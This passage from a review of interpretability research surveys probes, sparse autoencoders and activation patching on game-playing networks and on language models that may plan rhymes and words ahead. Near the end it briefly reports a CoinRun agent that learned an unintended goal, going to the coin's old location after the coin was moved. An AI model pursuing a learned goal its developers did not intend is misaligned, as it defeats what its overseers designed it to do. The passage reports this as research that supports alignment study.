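| Board reconstruction, chess | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Board reconstruction, Othello | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The low scores for the untrained networks show that the autoencoders find something the models learned. High reconstruction with middling coverage suggests that the autoencoders often split one property among several narrow features. The probes recover almost the whole board from the same activations, so the network does contain the information that the autoencoders miss.

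Autoencoders with 8,192 features did better than those with 4,096 on both of the new measures, but no better on the older, indirect ones.

### How far to trust the scores

Karvonen and colleagues chose the properties themselves, so a real feature that isn't on their list doesn't raise the score. They also point out that the scores don't show whether the features are useful for anything else. Chess may also be an unusually hard case. A position can have 32 pieces, and a method that allows only a few active features has to combine the pieces somehow, so a low score could be due as much to the game as to the method.

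In *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, Du, Hong and colleagues (2025) used autoencoders to search an Othello model for features that mark stable discs, which neither player can flip for the rest of the game. They found candidates mostly in layers 2 to 4, but the results varied with the autoencoder's random initialization. They acknowledge that the features may respond to something simpler, such as discs on edges and in corners.

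Benchmarks for language models have worse problems. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six tests from SAEBench, the standard collection. Chanin repeated each test on the same autoencoder with different random seeds, tracked the scores during training, and checked three of the tests on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features. Two tests, which delete the features linked to a concept and measure the effect on probes, failed badly. At some settings, both gave lower scores the longer an autoencoder had trained. When Chanin compared four variants of one design, only seven of 34 scores reliably separated them.

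Chanin did not audit the board-game scores, which might be just as noisy. But the audit shows the value of knowing the right answers, because the artificial activations exposed errors that would be hard to prove on text. Board games are a compromise between artificial activations and text, since researchers know many of the right answers but the network has still learned its own way of representing them.

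A more direct problem with using games as a test is that a method that works better on game-playing policies can work worse on language models. The last step of a network amplifies some directions in its activations more than others. In *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, Xiao and Wilson (2026) trained autoencoders with and without this amplification. Removing it improved the average reconstruction of the network's output scores in game-playing policies, but in three language models, keeping it gave the better reconstruction in 17 of 18 settings. Some of this may come from the amount of training, since longer training nearly closed the gap in one of their controls.

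Board games therefore seem more useful for exposing a poor method than for choosing between two good ones. If an autoencoder can't find the pieces on a chessboard, there is little reason to trust it to find vaguer concepts.

### Looking for plans in text

The results on AlphaZero, Othello and Leela Chess Zero have encouraged researchers to look for planning in language models. Ma and Rui (2026) cite these results as motivation in *Where's the Plan?*. In their task, a model reads the first line of a rhyming couplet, which might end in "fright", and writes the second. It could choose a rhyme like "night" before it starts the second line, or only when it gets to the end.

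Probes and activation patching work on these models with little change, but researchers have to find out where to apply them. In Leela, a future move involves particular squares, and the Sokoban agent's plan is laid out on the board. Text has no comparable layout to show researchers where to look. Ma and Rui examined the last word of the first line and the line break after it.

Probes could predict the coming rhyme well from the activations at the line break in the largest model of each of three families. Ma and Rui then replaced those activations with ones from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of the new lines switched to the other rhyme. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the replacement had almost no effect, so these models seem to go back to the earlier rhyming word when they produce the rhyme. The causal result comes from only five pairs of prompts, but the difference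 between the models is large.

The Hex study left open the same question of whether a model uses what it represents. Here researchers measured both representation and use. From probes alone, they would have concluded that all three models had a plan.

The mechanism in Gemma looks somewhat like the one in Leela, because attention heads carry the relevant information to where the model uses it. However, patching any single head in Gemma had no measurable effect, and Ma and Rui had to patch five together. Leela's head carries information about a move nobody has played yet, while Gemma's heads carry a rhyme sound that the first line has already fixed, so the couplet is weaker evidence of look-ahead.

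*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets a stricter standard. A model plans only if it represents a future word, and that representation both causes it to write the word and shapes the words before it. For example, a model completing "Someone who handles financial records is" needs to represent "accountant" in advance to write "an" and not "a".

Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. Only the largest reliably wrote "an" where it belonged. Removing the features for the planned word made "an" less likely, and strengthening them helped smaller models use "an" correctly. In couplets, changing the rhyme features often changed the rhyme that the larger models wrote, but the rest of the line didn't lead up to the new rhyme any better. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that even the 14-billion-parameter model rarely plans several words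 ahead.

Models also differ on the same prompt. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) reuse the first line of a couplet, about a carrot and ending in "grab it", that earlier researchers had given Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Claude prepared "rabbit" as its rhyme before starting the second line, and ended with "habit" when the earlier researchers suppressed the features for "rabbit". The much smaller Gemma-2-2B also ended its line with "habit", but Nainani and colleagues found no sign that it had chosen the word in advance. On programming tasks, the same model sometimes planned and sometimes improvised, even from one piece of text to the next.

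Their study also shows how much more computation larger models can require. Mapping one Leela puzzle square by square takes 960 patched runs. Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers with about 16,000 features each, so testing every feature on a 100-token text would take about 42 million runs (the paper reports 4.2 million). Nainani and colleagues had to narrow the search first, which risks missing a plan that is spread over many weak features.

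*Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin et al., 2025) reports that models plan further ahead on some tasks than on others, and that they keep information about correct continuations they don't use. The second result resembles Cruz's finding that Leela processes two good lines at once.

None of these studies runs the same experiment on a game network and a language model, so any comparison is rough. But size alone can't explain the difference, because Leela's network has 109 million weights, less than 1% as many as the Qwen model that rarely plans ahead.

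Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the usual training of language models puts little pressure on them to plan. At every step, the model is given the correct preceding text, even where it would have written something else, so it never has to continue from a sentence it prepared badly. They expect reinforcement learning on a model's own output to increase that pressure. The Sokoban agent fits this idea, since one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Leela fits less well, because it learned from stored positions and didn't have to play on from its own mistakes. Its training targets came from a search, though, so they reflected what happens several moves later.

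### A language model learns noughts and crosses

In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) examined what reinforcement learning changes inside a language model. They trained three small models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights, to choose moves in noughts and crosses. The game has only 5,478 reachable positions, so a program can find the best moves in all of them.

Each prompt describes a board in words. The model writes some reasoning and then a move, and it earns rewards for a legal move, the right format and the right answer. The training method, GRPO, samples several answers to each prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

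The best model chose an optimal move in 75.6% of positions, up from 8.0%. It did about as well on positions it hadn't trained on, so it hadn't simply memorised the answers. It drew all 16 complete games against a fast commercial model.

Nagar and Tan then trained probes on the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model writes any reasoning. The scores are AUCs, so random guessing would score about 0.5.

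| Property of the position | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Whose turn it is | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Early, middle or late in the game | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shared pattern in a row, column or diagonal | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Strategic situation, such as "must block" | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Same position after rotation or reflection | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Reinforcement learning did not make any of these properties easier to read. To see whether it changed how prominent they were, Nagar and Tan passed the activations through a sparse autoencoder trained on general text, reduced the result to two dimensions, and measured how well each property separated the positions along the main axis. In a middle layer, separation by turn fell from 5,285 to 316 after reinforcement learning, while separation by stage of the game rose from 274 to 2,330. Separation by strategic situation rose only from 82 to 194, and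 separation by symmetry stayed very low.

They conclude that the model learned to rely more on information already in the prompt and did not form new strategic concepts. Part of this conclusion depends on the flattening, which can distort distances. As a check, they took the direction along which the raw activations vary most and measured how much of that variation each property explains. The share for turn fell from 0.151 to 0.062, consistent with the first result. But the share for stage of the game stayed at about 0.20, so its large rise may be a product of the method.

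Patching located the choice of move much later in the network. Nagar and Tan built 100 pairs of boards that differ in the location of one piece and have different best moves. They then copied the activations at the answer position from one board to the other. At layer 25 of 28, this made the model choose the source board's best move in 66 cases, compared with 10 without patching. The same patch at three earlier layers changed nothing.

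Some of the model's behaviour suggests that it exploits patterns rather than reasons. Its accuracy fell from 75.6% to 50.3% when the prompt drew the board with text characters instead of describing it. It also chose matching moves on rotated or reflected boards only slightly more than half the time. However, Leela Zero also treats rotated positions differently, and it can clearly play Go.

A bigger problem is that the probes read the model's activations before it writes its reasoning, and it might work out forks and blocks only as it writes. Nagar and Tan list this among their limitations. The written reasoning is not enough to show whether this happens, because it sometimes misdescribes the board and still ends in the best move.

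The study is nevertheless a reason for caution in generalizing from the AlphaZero findings. Human concepts became readable in AlphaZero during reinforcement learning, but in this study they hardly changed even though playing strength rose enormously. AlphaZero started from random weights and trained for a million steps, while these models had already learned from huge amounts of text and trained for only 2,240 steps. Their reward also covered one move at a time, so training still didn't require them to play on from the positions their moves led to. Reinforcement learning may affect a network trained from scratch quite differently from one that has already been trained.

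### An agent that has to guess the rule

Chess and Go players know the rules and can see the whole board, which makes these games a poor model of most real tasks. In the Game of Hidden Rules, the agent has to put coloured shapes into four buckets without being told which shape goes where. It learns only whether the game accepts each move. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies a six-layer transformer on a version with two possible rules. Every shape belongs in a different bucket under each rule, so a single move reveals which rule applies. Circles, for example, go in bucket 0 under one rule and bucket 1 under the other.

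The agent first imitated moves generated by a program and then improved by reinforcement learning. In the games Tan and colleagues show, it tries a move that fits one rule and switches to the other rule if the game rejects the move. Its weights stay fixed during these games, so it must detect the rejection from its record of earlier moves.

The sparse autoencoder minimises

|ĥ − h|² + β|z| + 0.1 × |G(z) − ℓ|²

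The first two terms are the usual ones for reconstructing the activations h from a few active features z. The third requires a linear function G to predict the agent's scores ℓ for its possible actions from the same features.

Some features are easy to interpret. One is active when the agent opens a game by putting a circle in bucket 1, a guess that is right about half the time. Tan and colleagues also selected features that were at least 80% precise for a chosen shape or bucket. At least one of these features was active in 78.5% of the decisions involving a given shape, and in all of those involving a given bucket.

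These scores are less impressive than they look. The features for a bucket make different errors, and when any of them was active, the agent chose that bucket only 51% of the time. The third term also trains the autoencoder to keep information about the agent's actions, which includes the chosen shape and bucket. A harder test would be to find a feature that represents the agent's current belief about the rule, regardless of which shape it is about to move, and change it to see whether the agent switches. Tan and colleagues didn't intervene on any features.

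The study does show that a small game can have hidden information and still have a known answer, so researchers can study an uncertain agent without giving up exact rules.

### The case for games and the case against

Neel Nanda, who now leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, has argued for reverse-engineering small reinforcement-learning agents because advanced AI will probably involve reinforcement learning. He wanted to know whether such agents model their environment or rely on rules of thumb, whether they plan, and whether they represent goals. His research agenda recommends using the smallest network that can do the task and a setting with simple, discrete states. Its suggestions included repeating the AlphaZero study on Leela Chess Zero and looking for planning in the agent that Guez and colleagues had trained on Sokoban. Researchers have since done both, and the Sokoban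 work produced one of the most complete accounts of any trained agent.

Critics can reply that researchers succeeded because the problem was small. The Sokoban plan is readable because each direction sits on its own square, and a coding agent's plan may not be laid out so neatly. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from Nanda's own team at Google DeepMind, describes the team's move away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards problems that matter directly for the safety of advanced AI. It recommends measuring progress on testable stand-in tasks and trying the simplest methods first. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda emphasises work on today's models.

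Games are still useful because researchers can check their methods against a board's known answers. Such a test can show, with little compute, that a simple probe beats a complicated autoencoder. But a stand-in task is only worth using if success on it predicts success on the real problem, and Xiao and Wilson's reversal shows that sometimes it doesn't. Du, Hong and colleagues defend small Othello models as test beds because they share an architecture with larger models and take less compute to run. The shared architecture is a good reason to expect the same tools to run on both, but a much weaker reason to expect both to have learned the same things.

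McGrath and colleagues argue for generalising on different grounds. They conclude that we should expect human concepts in a wider range of systems, since even AlphaZero has them. If so, language models should be easier cases, because they learn from human writing.

The weakness in this argument is that chess players had already named the concepts and programmers had turned them into code. Nobody has a formula for honesty or for a user's intentions comparable to the ones Stockfish has for chess concepts. Even in chess, the named concepts explain the last layers of the network poorly. A larger agent may well have human concepts that researchers can't label accurately enough to find.

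Failures may carry over from small games to larger agents better than successes do. KataGo plays Go at a superhuman level but still misjudges large circular groups, even though the game has exact rules and KataGo was trained on millions of positions. An agent that works with language and software encounters far more varied situations, so there is no reason to expect fewer such gaps. If probes can mislead researchers about a Hex board, they can also mislead them about a conversation.

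Games are less useful for studying goals. A chess agent is trained only to win, and the Sokoban agent's goal is built into the weights that start its paths. Nanda's agenda suggests one way to learn more, which is to study CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent has to reach a coin. During training the coin was always in the same place, and when researchers moved it, the agent still went to the old place. So an agent trained on a game with a single fixed reward can learn a goal that nobody intended, and its network is small enough to search for the difference between the intended goal and the learned one. But users can give a language model a new goal in every prompt, which they can't do with AlphaZero, Leela or the Sokoban agent.
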